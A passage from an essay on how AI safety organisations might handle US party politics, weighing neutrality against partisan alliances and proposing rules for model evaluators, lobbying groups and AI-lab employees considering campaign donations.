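Allying with one party could do the most harm by weakening voters' unusually wide agreement about the danger. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, hearing mostly Democrats call for AI laws could make Republican voters more sceptical of the danger. Party leaders may polarise voters whatever safety groups do. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) finds that the front-runners for the 2028 presidential election are already clearly divided on the issue. That weakens the case for neutrality a little, since safety groups can't prevent the split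 by themselves, but it also makes an alliance with the losing party more damaging.

### The case for dividing the work

A coalition needs some members that candidates want to please and others that officials find credible, and one organisation can hardly be both. Campaign groups can reward and punish candidates while research institutes brief whoever wins. Public First Action already does part of the campaign groups' job. It sends a questionnaire on AI to candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

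Members can also divide the work by audience. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes the backlash against AI as a source of unlikely allies. Sanders and Bannon can each warn their own side without endorsing the other. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter asking the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders for binding safety standards, independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The signatories included the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

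Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, extends the two-party approach to the presidential race. Herd argues for electing a president from either party who is sincerely worried about AI, since a president can slow development without waiting for Congress. Herd expects every candidate to sound cautious in the general election, so the real choice will come in the primaries, and supporters have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates. A commenter replied that AI would decide few primary votes, citing a poll in which 51% of voters saw no difference between the parties on AI or did not care. Herd answered that public opinion can change very fast, as it did before the COVID-19 lockdowns. But endorsing a candidate in each primary means opposing the others, one of whom may become president.

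The main problem with dividing the work is that one group's endorsement can reduce trust in the others. In Zhang's experiment, *Nature*'s endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in other scientists by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Suppose three campaign groups endorse Democrats, Republicans hear of all three, and each endorsement lowers their trust in a neutral institute by that much. Their trust in the institute would fall by 0.39 to 0.48 standard deviations, roughly half to three-quarters of the drop *Nature* suffered from its own endorsement. The total could be smaller, because people react less to endorsements they expect. But an institute with several partisan allies may still lose much of the trust it earned through its own restraint.

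The division can survive if outsiders can tell the members apart, and sometimes they can. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which safety advocates widely criticised. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. A legislator who followed the dispute would have learned that Anthropic and the advocates are not one lobby. But the dispute was about how strict a law should be, so Republicans could not have learned from it which groups stay out of elections.

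FAR.AI's link to campaigners is harder to explain away, because the research nonprofit signed the September letter alongside them. The two groups that relied most on attacks in 2026 opposed almost only Republicans, so the campaigning half of the coalition looks Democratic, even though Public First has a Republican committee. Dividing the work is probably safe for an institute that officials of both parties know well, because they can judge it by its own record, but it is much riskier for a new institute they have never dealt with.

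### An evaluator that needs access under any administration

No experiment has compared these courses for AI safety groups, so the rules proposed for the evaluator, the advocacy group and the laboratory employee are judgements.

An organisation that tests AI models, such as METR, should stay neutral. The White House wants outside auditors now, and the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent organisations to check models. An evaluator could work under a Republican administration this winter and under a law written mainly by Democrats a year later. Any company whose model it fails will also look for a reason to dismiss the report.

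The evaluator should forbid endorsements and campaign work in its own name, and ask its leaders and the people who sign its reports not to give to candidates or super PACs. It should explain to legislators what tests can and can't detect, but not lobby for laws that require audits, because they would bring it customers. It should also refuse money from groups that fund campaigns.

A board with members acceptable to both parties should enforce these rules and approve the choice of director. In California, where METR is based, the board could not simply dismiss an employee for a political donation, because state law protects employees' political activity. It could ask staff to pledge voluntarily to follow the rules before they start signing reports. If a lead tester broke that pledge by giving $1,000 to a super PAC in the month before signing a report that delays a model's release, the evaluator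 should disclose the gift, have someone else check the work and publish both reviews.

These rules would not have prevented the attacks on METR in September, which concerned a funder's Anthropic shares. Limiting an evaluator's funding from people with a stake in the companies it tests may matter more, but could cost it much of its budget. Strict neutrality may also drive away the testers who care most about the danger, and it would not win over a party that had turned against independent testing. But an evaluator's value depends mostly on people believing its results, so it has more to lose and less to gain from a partisan act than other AI safety organisations do.

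### An advocacy group that lobbies

The two options are more evenly balanced for a group whose job is to get a law passed. Over the next two years, it should lobby as hard as it likes but stay out of elections. It needs the support of four Republican senators, and unlike campaign groups, it can offer them a way to back the law without helping people who tried to defeat their colleagues.

The group should forbid endorsements, pre-election advertisements about candidates, and sharing leaders with a super PAC. It can still criticise a senator's vote in plain terms, provided it would criticise a senator of either party for the same vote. The ban on shared leaders would affect existing groups such as ARI. Brad Carson was its president when he and Chris Stewart launched the Public First network in 2025, so a Republican aide could easily connect ARI's letters with the network's campaigns.

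The law would do little to enforce such a rule, because a social welfare group may endorse candidates. The board would have to enforce it, backed by funders who make neutrality a condition of their grants. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, has given tens of millions of dollars to help elect Democratic presidents, so a neutrality condition from Coefficient Giving would look hypocritical to Republicans. A breach could be as small as a director's post telling voters to remove a Republican senator. The group should correct it the same day, first privately with the senator's office and then publicly, and discipline the director as it would for an attack on a Democrat.

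There is a good case against this rule. Senators may change their positions because they fear losing their seats, and a group that never threatens them depends on others to do it, so it would benefit from campaigns it officially disapproves of. Its Republican contacts may also listen politely and vote no. The group should therefore reconsider at the end of 2027. If no Republican senator has publicly supported a binding safety law by then, its cross-party credibility is achieving very little, and open alliance with the Democrats becomes the better choice for 2028.

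### A laboratory employee considering a campaign donation

In 2026, one person could give a Senate candidate at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined. Peltola's campaign in Alaska raised $36.9 million from January to mid-October, according to Hanson, so a maximum donation would have been about one dollar in every 5,300 the campaign raised. Outside groups spent more than $100 million on the same race. A researcher at an AI company who gave the maximum to a candidate who favours stronger AI rules would barely help the campaign, and the public record would show the researcher's name and employer for years.

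The harm a donation does depends on who gives it. If most of a company's staff already give to one party, a donation from one more engineer changes little. A donation from a researcher who signs safety reports, testifies to Congress or speaks for the company does more harm, because opponents can use it to discredit a particular piece of evidence. People in those roles should not give to candidates or super PACs. Everyone else should feel free to, preferably after asking a colleague who votes for the other party how the donation would look.

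Nobody outside the company has the authority to enforce this, and an employer in California can't safely try. It would have to be a pledge among colleagues, with disapproval as the only penalty. A researcher might break it by testifying about a dangerous model in March and then, in June, donating to the opponent of a senator on the committee. The senator's staff could find the donation in the next campaign finance filing, and the senator could read it out when the researcher's findings come up again.

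Citizens have a right to donate, and donating is one way to counter the industry's money. If researchers don't give while executives such as OpenAI's Greg Brockman give millions, candidates will hear mostly from the executives. This is a strong reason for people in less visible jobs to donate, but a weaker one for a senior researcher, whose testimony can reach senators of both parties and helps the cause more than a $7,000 donation.
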